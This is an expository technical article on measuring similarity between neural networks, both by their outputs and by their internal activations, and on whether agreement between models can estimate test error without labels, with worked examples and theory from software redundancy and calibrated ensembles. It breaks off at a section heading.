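# Does similarity between neural networks predict that they generalise alike, and can it replace missing labels?

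## The claim, and how similarity between models is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network example inputs, compares its answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to improve the answers. Much of the research on comparing networks concerns classification, in which the network picks one answer from a fixed list. For example, it might classify a photograph as showing one of ten kinds of object, or a film review as positive or negative. The correct answer for an input is called its label. People supply many labels by hand, which is slow and expensive.

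A trained network, or model, is useful only if it also works on inputs it wasn't trained on. Its test error is the share of these new inputs that it gets wrong, and its accuracy is one minus its test error. A model generalises well if its test error is low. Computing test error directly requires labels for the new inputs, and a result measured on one kind of data may not hold for another. For example, a model trained on X-rays from one hospital's scanner may do worse on images from a different scanner. This kind of difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

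Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A single number, the seed, fixes both. Two runs with different seeds therefore end with different weights, even with the same data and architecture (the layout of the layers and their connections), and the resulting models give different answers on some inputs. Still, models for the same task often make the same mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that image classifiers with quite different architectures shared mistakes much more often than they would by chance. Measurements on one model might therefore stand in for measurements that nobody has made on another.

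### What the claim says

In *GIST*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) state the intuition that "the more two DNN models share similar knowledge, the more they should generalize similarly" (DNN stands for deep neural network). It follows, they suggest, that a program that searches for inputs on which a given model fails should find similar inputs for two similar models built for the same task. They set out to test a narrower hypothesis, that the more similar two models are in their "knowledge", the more the properties of their generated test sets should overlap. They arrived at this hypothesis while looking for a way to reuse tests generated for one network on another, after noticing that tests transferred best within certain pairs, such as the language model BERT and its derivative DistilBERT.

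Tambon and colleagues rightly put "knowledge" in quotation marks, since their argument defines it only through the similarity measures that stand in for it, of which they try six. The claim is therefore several claims, one for each pairing of a similarity measure with something it might predict.

"Generalise alike" is also loose, and can mean at least four things. The weakest is equal accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 50% accuracy each may fail on completely different inputs, so that one is right exactly where the other is wrong. A stricter meaning is that the models make errors on the same inputs. An input that both models get wrong is a shared error, even if their answers differ.

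An even stricter measure is whether two models give the same wrong answer. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, explain the difference with an exam. The questions two students miss show something about what each has learned. If they also keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding of the course, or the questions may be ambiguous. Likewise, a badly chosen label can make any two models look alike.

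The remaining sense concerns fault types. A fault is an input on which the model's answer differs from the label, and a fault type is a cluster of faults that appear to share a cause. If a model classifies a hundred photographs of dogs as cats, those are a hundred faults but perhaps only one type. Tambon and colleagues find the clusters automatically by grouping failing inputs whose internal features, labels and predicted answers lie close together.

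If two models always give the same wrong answers, they make errors on the same inputs, so they also have equal accuracy. But models with equal accuracy can make errors on different inputs, and models that make errors on the same inputs can give different wrong answers. Fault types don't fit into this order, because two models can have the same type of fault without sharing any errors. For example, one model may mistake half of the dogs for cats, while the other does the same with the other half.

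Two models can make exactly the same mistakes and still work differently inside. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different procedures. They argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

### Two uses of similarity as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that cannot be measured. Similarity between models can serve as a proxy in two quite different situations.

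In the first situation, someone wants to know a model's accuracy on new inputs that have no labels. They also have other models for the same task, perhaps from an ensemble, which is a set of models whose predictions are pooled. They can run all the models on the new inputs, and the rate at which the predictions agree may indicate how often they are right. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) made an early suggestion of this kind in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, although they compared internal activations rather than predictions. They trained groups of five image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and made the networks wider from one group to the next. Distance between the networks in a group correlated with test accuracy at −0.96, and they proposed that one might use this to predict test performance without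 held-out labelled data. But the correlation is across networks of different widths, and width plausibly makes networks both more accurate and more alike, so the result does not show that similarity would rank networks of equal width.

In the other situation, somebody has already tested one or more reference models for the same task, and the aim is to predict the faults of a new model, the model under test, from those of a similar reference model. Tambon and colleagues had this use in mind. They lack the failing inputs that a full search on the new model would have produced. Any stand-in must be computable without those inputs and must correlate with how well an old test set covers the missing faults.

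Models' tendency to make the same mistakes makes it easier to predict one model's faults from another's, but harder to estimate accuracy from agreement. If two models are wrong on exactly the same inputs and give the same wrong answers, the faults of one can be predicted perfectly from the faults of the other. But their agreement rate is 100% whether their accuracy is 95% or 40%. Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore depends on models erring differently at least some of the time.

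### Comparing what two models answer

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) surveys several dozen similarity measures and sorts them into two families. Measures of functional similarity compare two models' outputs on the same inputs, while measures of representational similarity compare their internal activations, the numbers that the neurons of some layer produce on the way to an answer. Functional measures are easier to interpret because an output such as "cat" means the same thing in both models.

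Take two models, A and B, and $N$ inputs. The crudest functional measure is the difference in accuracy, $|a_A - a_B|$, where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the two accuracies. It captures equal accuracy and nothing else. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the answers $\hat{y}^A_i$ and $\hat{y}^B_i$ differ:

$$\text{Dis}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}^A_i \neq \hat{y}^B_i\}$$

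Two models' accuracies limit their disagreement rate. Models with error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ must disagree on at least $|e_A - e_B|$ of the inputs and can disagree on at most $e_A + e_B$ of them (or on all, if the sum exceeds one). Two very accurate models therefore have a low disagreement rate whether or not they make the same mistakes.

Most classifiers produce more than a bare answer. They assign a probability to every option, and the answer is the option with the highest one. Goel and colleagues show what gets lost when one looks only at the answer. Outputs of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) count as a full disagreement although they are nearly identical, while (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) count as agreement. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$, avoids this. It equals $\text{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_o p(o)\log\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$,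 summed over the options $o$. Its value changes when $p$ and $q$ trade places, so Tambon and colleagues average the two directions, writing $p^A_i$ and $p^B_i$ for the models' distributions on input $i$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\text{KL}(p^A_i\|p^B_i) + \text{KL}(p^B_i\|p^A_i)\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the value is 0.0008 for the nearly identical pair above and 1.09 for the other pair. It becomes infinite if only one model gives an option zero probability. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays finite.

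None of these measures removes the effect of accuracy. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced to compare image classifiers with people, does so by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences for agreement between two human raters. The calculation begins with the observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong. Next comes the overlap that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would have by chance:

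$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_A a_B + (1-a_A)(1-a_B)$$

For two models with 90% accuracy this is 0.82, and for two with 50% it is 0.5, which is why the raw overlap makes accurate models look alike. Error consistency is the observed excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Unrelated models would score 0. A score of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs, and a negative score means they share fewer errors than expected by chance. The correction is imperfect when accuracies are far apart. A model with 95% accuracy and one with 60% can score at most 0.15, even if the worse model makes every error the better one makes.

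"Unrelated" here describes models whose errors fall at random over the inputs, as if all inputs were equally hard. Real inputs vary in difficulty, and every model may get a blurred photograph wrong. Xu and colleagues object that a score based only on when models err can reflect such uncertainty in the data instead of any likeness in how the models decide. This hardly matters for predicting faults, since a shared failure is useful to know about whatever its cause, but it matters a good deal for the claim that the two models share knowledge.

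Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each model gives. Two models that are always wrong, and always in different ways, score a perfect 1. Xu and colleagues respond with misclassification agreement, which discards every input except the shared errors and computes Cohen's kappa on the wrong answers that remain. Goel and colleagues take another route, with a single measure that covers all inputs and uses probabilities as well. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Its observed part is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own distribution:

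$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{o} p^A_i(o)\,p^B_i(o)$$

For the chance part, let $\bar{p}_A$ be the average probability that model A gives to the correct option, and $\bar{p}_B$ the same for B. This average comes close to the accuracy when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Good calibration, the property that answers given with probability $q$ are right a fraction $q$ of the time, is not enough: a calibrated model that always gives its preferred one of two options 0.8 has 80% accuracy, but its average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Goel and colleagues then imagine two independent models that give the correct option exactly these probabilities and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If question $i$ has $m_i$ options, such models agree with probability

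$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_A\bar{p}_B + (1-\bar{p}_A)(1-\bar{p}_B)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i - 1}$$

and CAPA combines the two parts as before, $\kappa_p = (c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}})/(1 - c^p_{\text{exp}})$. The even spread is an assumption, and exam writers know that it is often false. Where one wrong option is a natural trap, models with nothing else in common will both choose it, and CAPA counts the coincidence as similarity.

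A small example from Goel and colleagues shows how using probabilities changes measured similarity. Two models answer two questions with two options each. Model A gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, while model B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong. Error consistency is therefore 1, but CAPA is 0.21. Goel and colleagues consider CAPA more accurate here because the models differ in confidence. But CAPA also depends on how confident the models are, even when they don't differ. If a model that gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.6 on every question is compared with an exact copy of itself, observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero.

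Users can avoid this by giving CAPA hard predictions, which assign probability 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. Hard predictions are also the only possible input when a model's probabilities are not available. With hard predictions and just two options per question, CAPA equals error consistency.

### A worked example

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, with four options each. Both have 80% accuracy, so each gets 200 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 120 questions, and on 90 of those they give the same wrong answer. The questions divide as follows.

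| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 720 |
| Only A right | 80 |
| Only B right | 80 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 90 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 30 |

The difference in accuracy is zero. The models give different answers on 80 + 80 + 30 = 190 questions, a disagreement rate of 0.19. For error consistency, the observed overlap is (720 + 120)/1,000 = 0.84 and the chance overlap is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so $\kappa$ = 0.16/0.32 = 0.50. CAPA on hard predictions counts only identical answers as agreement, so observed agreement is (720 + 90)/1,000 = 0.81. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, and $\kappa_p$ ≈ 0.157/0.347 ≈ 0.45. Unrelated models with these accuracies would both be wrong on about 40 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 13 of them, so these two are much more alike than chance by either measure.

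Only the disagreement rate can be computed without labels. Error consistency needs them to find which answers are right and to compute the two accuracies. CAPA's observed agreement needs no labels, but its chance term does, because $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$ are averages over correct options. Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. Suppose the models had 90% accuracy instead, with 100 errors each, and shared only 5 of them, with the same wrong answer every time. They would again disagree on 190 questions, but error consistency would be about −0.06. The same disagreement rate of 0.19 can thus come from models that share most of their errors or from models that share almost none, and you cannot tell which from the outputs alone.

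Cohen's kappa in its original form needs no labels, because it estimates chance agreement from how often each model gives each answer. This corrects for agreement due to favouring the same letters, but not for agreement due to accuracy. If both models in the main example use the four letters equally often, chance agreement is 0.25 and kappa is about 0.75. But two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would already score about 0.54, because both are usually right.

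### Comparing internal activations

Most representational measures need no labels, but they require access to the inside of both models, which the owners of many commercial systems do not give. Researchers feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks and record the activations of one chosen layer in each. The activations from one network form a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Those from the other form a matrix $Y$, which may have a different number of columns. Researchers usually then subtract each column's mean from its entries. For the layer, Tambon and colleagues use the last one before the part of the network that produces the answer, reasoning that it does a comparable job in every architecture.

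Comparing $X$ and $Y$ entry by entry would be meaningless, because a neuron in one network has no particular counterpart in the other. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their connections, does not change the network's outputs. Every representational measure therefore ignores some differences, and the main measures differ in which ones they ignore.

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, looks for signals that the two layers have in common. It begins by finding a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Call that correlation $\rho_1$. It then finds the next best pair, under the condition that the new sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the narrower layer runs out, which gives a list $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_c$. Earlier work took the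 plain average. Morcos and colleagues showed why that misleads: in networks whose performance had stopped changing, many of these directions were still drifting, which suggests that they carry noise which the network does not need. So they weight each correlation by how much of A's activity lies along it:

$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i}\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_{i}\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_{j}|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

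Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum of A's neurons, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the column of activations of A's $j$-th neuron. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Swapping the two networks can change it, because the weights come from A alone.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of networks, avoids matching neurons altogether. For each network separately, one computes the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs. The result is an $n \times n$ table, $XX^{\top}$ for A and $YY^{\top}$ for B, in which a large entry means that the network represents the two inputs alike. One then multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds everything up. This sum equals $\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the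 sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the size of each table puts the result between 0 and 1:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

This version uses a linear kernel, the most common choice. Tambon and colleagues and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) both print the formula with the two norms in the denominator squared. This must be a mistake, because a layer compared with itself would then generally not score 1.

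Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the most literal of the three. Picture each network's activations as a cloud of $n$ points. One rotates or reflects A's cloud until it lies as close as possible to B's, and the remaining squared distance is the measure:

$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$$

The last term contains the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The right-hand side can also be computed for layers of different widths. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale both clouds to unit size, so the value lies between 0 (identical up to rotation) and 2. Klabunde and colleagues define the distance as the square root of this quantity.

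A small example shows how CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance differ. Suppose a layer with two neurons gives four inputs the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If a second network produces the same points rotated by 90 degrees, CKA and PWCCA are both 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. If it instead produces the original points with its second neuron ten times weaker, the last two become (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). PWCCA remains at 1, because rescaling a neuron does not change its correlations, but CKA drops to 0.71 and the squared Procrustes distance between the scaled point clouds rises to 0.45.

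Kornblith and colleagues think that such a stretch should count as a difference. One argument against this is that the next layer could undo the stretch by adjusting its weights. But networks trained from different starting weights develop similar dominant directions, so scale appears to carry information, and it also affects the course of training. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that a measure which ignores every invertible linear change of the activations gives the same score to all full-rank layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. PWCCA does not ignore all such changes, because the weights it gives its correlations depend on scale, but for these layers all the correlations equal 1, so the weights make no difference. PWCCA is therefore informative only when there are more inputs than neurons.

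In practice the measures often give conflicting results, even, according to Ding and colleagues, on whether networks that differ only in their random seed learn similar representations. A representational score also doesn't translate directly into a functional one. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models give clearly different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But models can also reach the same answers through dissimilar activations.

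## What agreement between models can and cannot reveal: the theory

Researchers have tried to derive test error from the disagreement rate, which needs no labels. A simple count shows how far this can go. Models A and B give different answers in two cases: either exactly one of them is wrong, or both are wrong and their wrong answers differ. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the two error rates, $s$ the share of inputs that are shared errors, and $w$ the share on which both models give the same wrong answer. Adding the error rates counts every shared error twice, so exactly one model is wrong on a share $e_A + e_B - 2s$ of the inputs. Both are wrong in different ways on a share $s - w$. The sum of the two is the disagreement rate:

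$$\text{Dis}(A,B) = e_A + e_B - s - w$$

In the example with 1,000 questions, this gives 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.19, which matches the direct count.

Without labels, one can measure the left-hand side but none of the four terms on the right. Suppose someone knows only that two equally accurate models disagree on 19% of four-option questions. If the models are never both wrong on the same question, each has an error rate of 9.5%. But both could also be wrong on every question, giving the same wrong answer on 81% of them and different wrong answers on the rest. Any accuracy from 0 to 90.5% is therefore possible. With two options per question, the range is only slightly narrower, from 9.5% to 90.5%. Disagreement gives a lower bound on error, since at least one of the models must have an error rate of at least half the disagreement rate, but it gives no useful upper bound.

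The identity also shows that disagreement undercounts the errors two models share. An error that only one model makes produces one disagreement. When both models are wrong on the same question, they produce one disagreement if their answers differ and none if their answers match. So the more alike two models' errors are, the fewer of them disagreement reveals. Two models with 20% error on four-option questions disagree on about 35% of the questions if their errors are unrelated. The pair in the example has the same test error but disagrees on only 19%.

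*Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) relates disagreement between two independently trained binary classifiers to the variance of their error. If a training run has probability $p$ of producing a model that gets a particular input wrong, two runs disagree on that input with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of the error from run to run. Half the disagreement on an input is therefore an unbiased estimate of this variance. The paper also shows that disagreement gives a lower bound on test error and an upper bound on how much a model's overall error rate varies between training sets. For instance, if two runs disagree on 2% of inputs on average, the variance of the error rate is at most 0.01, so its standard deviation is at most ten percentage points. Disagreement cannot detect a mistake that every run makes, because $p = 1$ and the runs never disagree on that input,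 even though the mistake counts fully towards test error.

### Why independently built models fail together

The simplest way to remove an unknown is to assume that the models' errors are independent, so that $s = e_A e_B$. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually wrong even if the people who build the models never talk to each other. They studied ordinary software, not neural networks. In critical systems such as flight control, several teams may write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers had long used redundant hardware in the same way, and there they could often assume that parts fail independently.

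Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of this population whose programs fail on $x$. They call $\theta$ the intensity of coincident errors, and later work such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* speaks of the varying difficulty of the inputs. If one draws two programs at random, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, because the draws are independent. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

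$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. Pairs of independently written programs therefore fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

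The same argument applies to neural networks if seeds take the place of programmers, so that $\theta(x)$ is the share of training runs whose models get $x$ wrong. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard and half of all runs fail on each, while 5% of runs fail on each of the remaining inputs. The average error rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. Two runs are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.027 of the inputs. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.095² ≈ 0.009, about a third as much.

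These runs share only the task and the training procedure, yet a typical pair has an error consistency of 0.21. In this model, error consistency is the variance of difficulty divided by $\bar{e}(1-\bar{e})$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average error rate. With two classes, the runs disagree on 2 × (0.095 − 0.02725) = 13.55% of inputs. Someone who assumed independent errors would solve $2e(1-e) = 0.1355$ and conclude that the error rate is 7.3%, when it is actually 9.5%.

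Assuming that programs fail independently is no safer when their error rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of a population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Majority voting among five programs lowers the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, but a calculation that assumes independence predicts a reduction of more than five orders of magnitude. Pushing the rate below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, while the independence calculation gives five.

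Voting can even increase the error rate on some inputs. If 60% of the programs in the population fail on an input, a single random program is wrong 60% of the time, while a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time. The failure rate approaches 100% as more programs are added, so a large ensemble can be consistently wrong on the same inputs.

The formula describes only the average pair. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on separate inputs, and that this doesn't refute the theorem, just as two heads in a row don't prove a coin biased. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini observe in *Modelling software design diversity* that the reliability of a particular system of this kind remains difficult to evaluate. Using one specific reference model for one specific model under test presents the same difficulty.

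The formula also assumes that both programs come from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs that teams develop with different methods, and shows that such diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the difficulty of an input for each method. The joint failure rate is now

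$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

and unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If two architectures each find 10% of inputs hard, as before, but not the same 10%, they fail together on only 0.7% of inputs, which is less than under independence. If they find the same inputs hard, the figure is 2.7% again. How far different architectures share their errors is thus a matter for measurement.

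### Three classifiers with independent errors

When errors really are independent, agreement alone is enough to determine accuracy. This takes at least three classifiers. Suppose there are two classes, and let $a_{12}$ be the share of inputs on which classifiers 1 and 2 agree. Two wrong answers always coincide here, so $s = w$. The identity becomes $a_{12} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}$, where $e_{12}$ is the rate of shared errors. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), start from this equation. If the errors are independent, then $e_{12} = e_1e_2$ and the equation factorises:

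$$2a_{12} - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

One pair of classifiers gives one equation with two unknowns. A third classifier adds one unknown but two more equations, and multiplying two of the equations and dividing by the third isolates a single error rate:

$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

If three classifiers have error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the factors $1-2e_i$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the agreement rates are $a_{12} = 0.74$, $a_{13} = 0.66$ and $a_{23} = 0.62$. The agreement rates alone are enough to compute $(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)/(2a_{23}-1) = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. The positive square root is 0.8, which gives $e_1 = 0.1$, and the other two error rates follow in the same way. The negative root would give error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which fit equally well because reversing every classifier's answers leaves their agreement unchanged. The method therefore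 also assumes that the classifiers do better than chance.

As early as 1979, Dawid and Skene estimated the error rates of doctors who had assessed the same patients when nobody knew the correct assessments. They assumed that the doctors' errors were independent given the true answer. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger kept this assumption in 2015 but let a classifier's error rate differ between the two classes.

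The method gives wrong error rates when classifiers share errors. Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 are wrong together on 8% of inputs instead of the 2% that independence implies, while classifier 3 still errs independently of them. The agreement rate between classifiers 1 and 2 rises from 0.74 to 0.86. The formula then gives error rates of about 0.01, 0.13 and 0.34 for the three classifiers, although the true rates are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It underestimates the best classifier's error rate by a factor of about ten and overestimates the independent classifier's.

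The user would see nothing wrong in the three agreement rates. The rate at which all three classifiers agree does not help either, because with two classes it equals $(a_{12} + a_{13} + a_{23} - 1)/2$ and so adds no information. The calculation fails visibly only in extreme cases. For example, if classifier 2 made every error that classifier 1 makes, the estimate of $e_1$ would be negative.

A fourth classifier allows a partial check of independence, since under independence $(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{34}-1)$ must equal $(2a_{13}-1)(2a_{24}-1)$. But it only detects dependence that differs between pairs. In the population of training runs with 10% hard inputs, every pair of typical runs agrees at the same rate, so the two products are equal. The method would estimate an error rate of 7.3% for every run, although the true rate is 9.5%.

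Platanios and colleagues recognise that classifiers seldom err independently. For $N$ classifiers, they use one agreement equation for every subset of two or more, giving $2^N - N - 1$ equations. The unknowns are the error rate of each classifier and the joint error rate of each such subset, $2^N - 1$ in total, so infinitely many solutions fit. They choose the solution in which errors are as close to independent as possible, by minimising the sum of the squared differences between each joint error rate and the product of the individual ones. On two real data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates.

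This weakens the assumption of independence but doesn't remove it. In the example with 8% shared errors, the false solution (0.01, 0.13, 0.34) fits the agreement rates with independent errors, so the procedure would select it over the true one. The procedure's success probably depends partly on which classifiers are used. Platanios and colleagues consider, for example, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city" or "fruit". One classifier uses spelling, such as whether a phrase ends in "burgh", and another uses the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". Classifiers that use such different evidence should be less likely to fail together than two copies of a network trained with different seeds.

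Other assumptions can also make it possible to bound or estimate error without labels. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) describes an earlier result by Dasgupta and colleagues for two classifiers that use separate sets of features, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links that point to it. If the two sets are independent given the true class, the disagreement between classifiers trained together on them gives an upper bound on their error rate. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints between tasks. For example, if no phrase can name both a city and a fruit, at least one answer must be wrong when a phrase is classified as both. Unlike agreement, such a constraint can reveal an error that all the classifiers share.

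### Calibrated ensembles

Training runs that differ only in their seeds do not have independent errors, but their disagreement is often close to their test error. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for pairs of networks trained on separate data sets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found it approximately true even for networks trained on the same data. The disagreement between two models with error rate $e$ could lie anywhere between 0 and $2e$, so a value near $e$ needs an explanation. By the accounting identity, disagreement equals $e$ only if $s + w = e$. With two classes, this means exactly half of each model's errors are shared.

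Nakkiran and Bansal found many inputs with more disagreement than error and many others with more error than disagreement. These differences roughly cancel out across the data, so the average rates are close. The finding contradicts one possible explanation for the match, which is that inputs are either so easy that every run gets them right or so hard that every run guesses at random. In that case the two rates would match on every input, because when runs guess among $K$ possible answers, a run is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$ and two runs disagree with the same probability.

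Jiang and colleagues trace the balance to calibration. Their ensemble consists of all the models that the training procedure could produce, and its probability for a class is the share of those models that choose the class. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the share of models that answer 0 on a given input. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all inputs with the same $q$, a fraction $q$ really belong to class 0. The theorem is that expected disagreement between two runs then equals the expected test error of one run. The proof takes the inputs with one value of $q$ at a time:

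1. Two random runs disagree if the first answers 0 and the second 1, or the other way round. The probability is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
2. A fraction $q$ of the inputs belongs to class 0, and a random run gets each of these wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining fraction $1-q$ belongs to class 1, and a random run gets each of these wrong with probability $q$. The expected error is therefore also $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
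3. The two rates are equal for every $q$, so they remain equal after averaging over all inputs.

For example, if 80% of runs answer 0 on certain inputs and the rest answer 1, two runs disagree on them 32% of the time. If 80% of these inputs belong to class 0, the error rate is also 32%. If only 70% do, because the ensemble is overconfident, disagreement is still 32% but the error rate is 38%. In general, if a fraction $q$ of runs answer 0 and a fraction $r$ of the inputs belong to class 0, error exceeds disagreement by $(r-q)(1-2q)$.

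This difference is largest where all runs agree. At $q = 1$ there is no disagreement, and the error rate is $1-r$. Calibration requires $r = 1$ here, so assuming it rules out unanimous errors, which are exactly the ones that disagreement cannot detect.

In the population with 10% hard inputs, 95% of runs give the correct answer on each easy input, so a majority of 95% is always right. A calibrated ensemble would be right in only 95% of such cases. This ensemble is therefore underconfident, and its disagreement rate of 13.55% exceeds its error rate of 9.5%. In a second, hypothetical world, the inputs and all the models' answers are the same, but one in twenty of the easy inputs in each class has the opposite label. On these relabelled inputs, 95% of runs are wrong. The error rate is now 0.05 + 0.855 × 0.05 + 0.045 × 0.95 = 13.55%, the same as the disagreement rate. The theorem holds in the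 second world but not in the first, and no amount of unlabelled data could show which of them one is in.

The theorem extends to more than two classes, and a weaker kind of calibration is enough. Let $N_q$ be the average number of classes per input that a share $q$ of the runs chooses, and let $C_q$ be the average number per input that are also correct. Jiang and colleagues call the ensemble class-aggregated calibrated if $C_q = qN_q$ for every $q$. This allows overconfidence about cats to offset underconfidence about dogs. A random run gives the correct answer with probability $q$ if a share $q$ of the runs chooses that answer, and two random runs both choose a given class with probability $q^2$. Hence

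$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_q q\,C_q = \sum_q q^2N_q = \mathbb{E}[\text{agreement}]$$

where the middle step uses calibration. If calibration is imperfect, the same sums give a bound. Jiang and colleagues define the class-aggregated calibration error, or CACE, as the total of $|C_q - qN_q|$ over all values of $q$. Since $q$ is at most 1,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{Dis}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{test error}]\big| = \Big|\sum_q q\,(C_q - qN_q)\Big| \le \text{CACE}$$

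(With infinitely many possible runs, the sums become integrals.) The bound holds for any training procedure, any source of randomness and any test data, but it can be loose. In one experiment with image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, the actual gap was 0.030 and the CACE was 0.098.

The theorem concerns averages over many runs, so it does not explain why a single pair was usually enough to estimate test error in the experiments. An ensemble of two of these image classifiers is badly calibrated, with a CACE of 0.45. Jiang and colleagues infer that disagreement and test error must vary unusually little between runs, but they give only a preliminary account of why.

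### The objection that the condition needs labels

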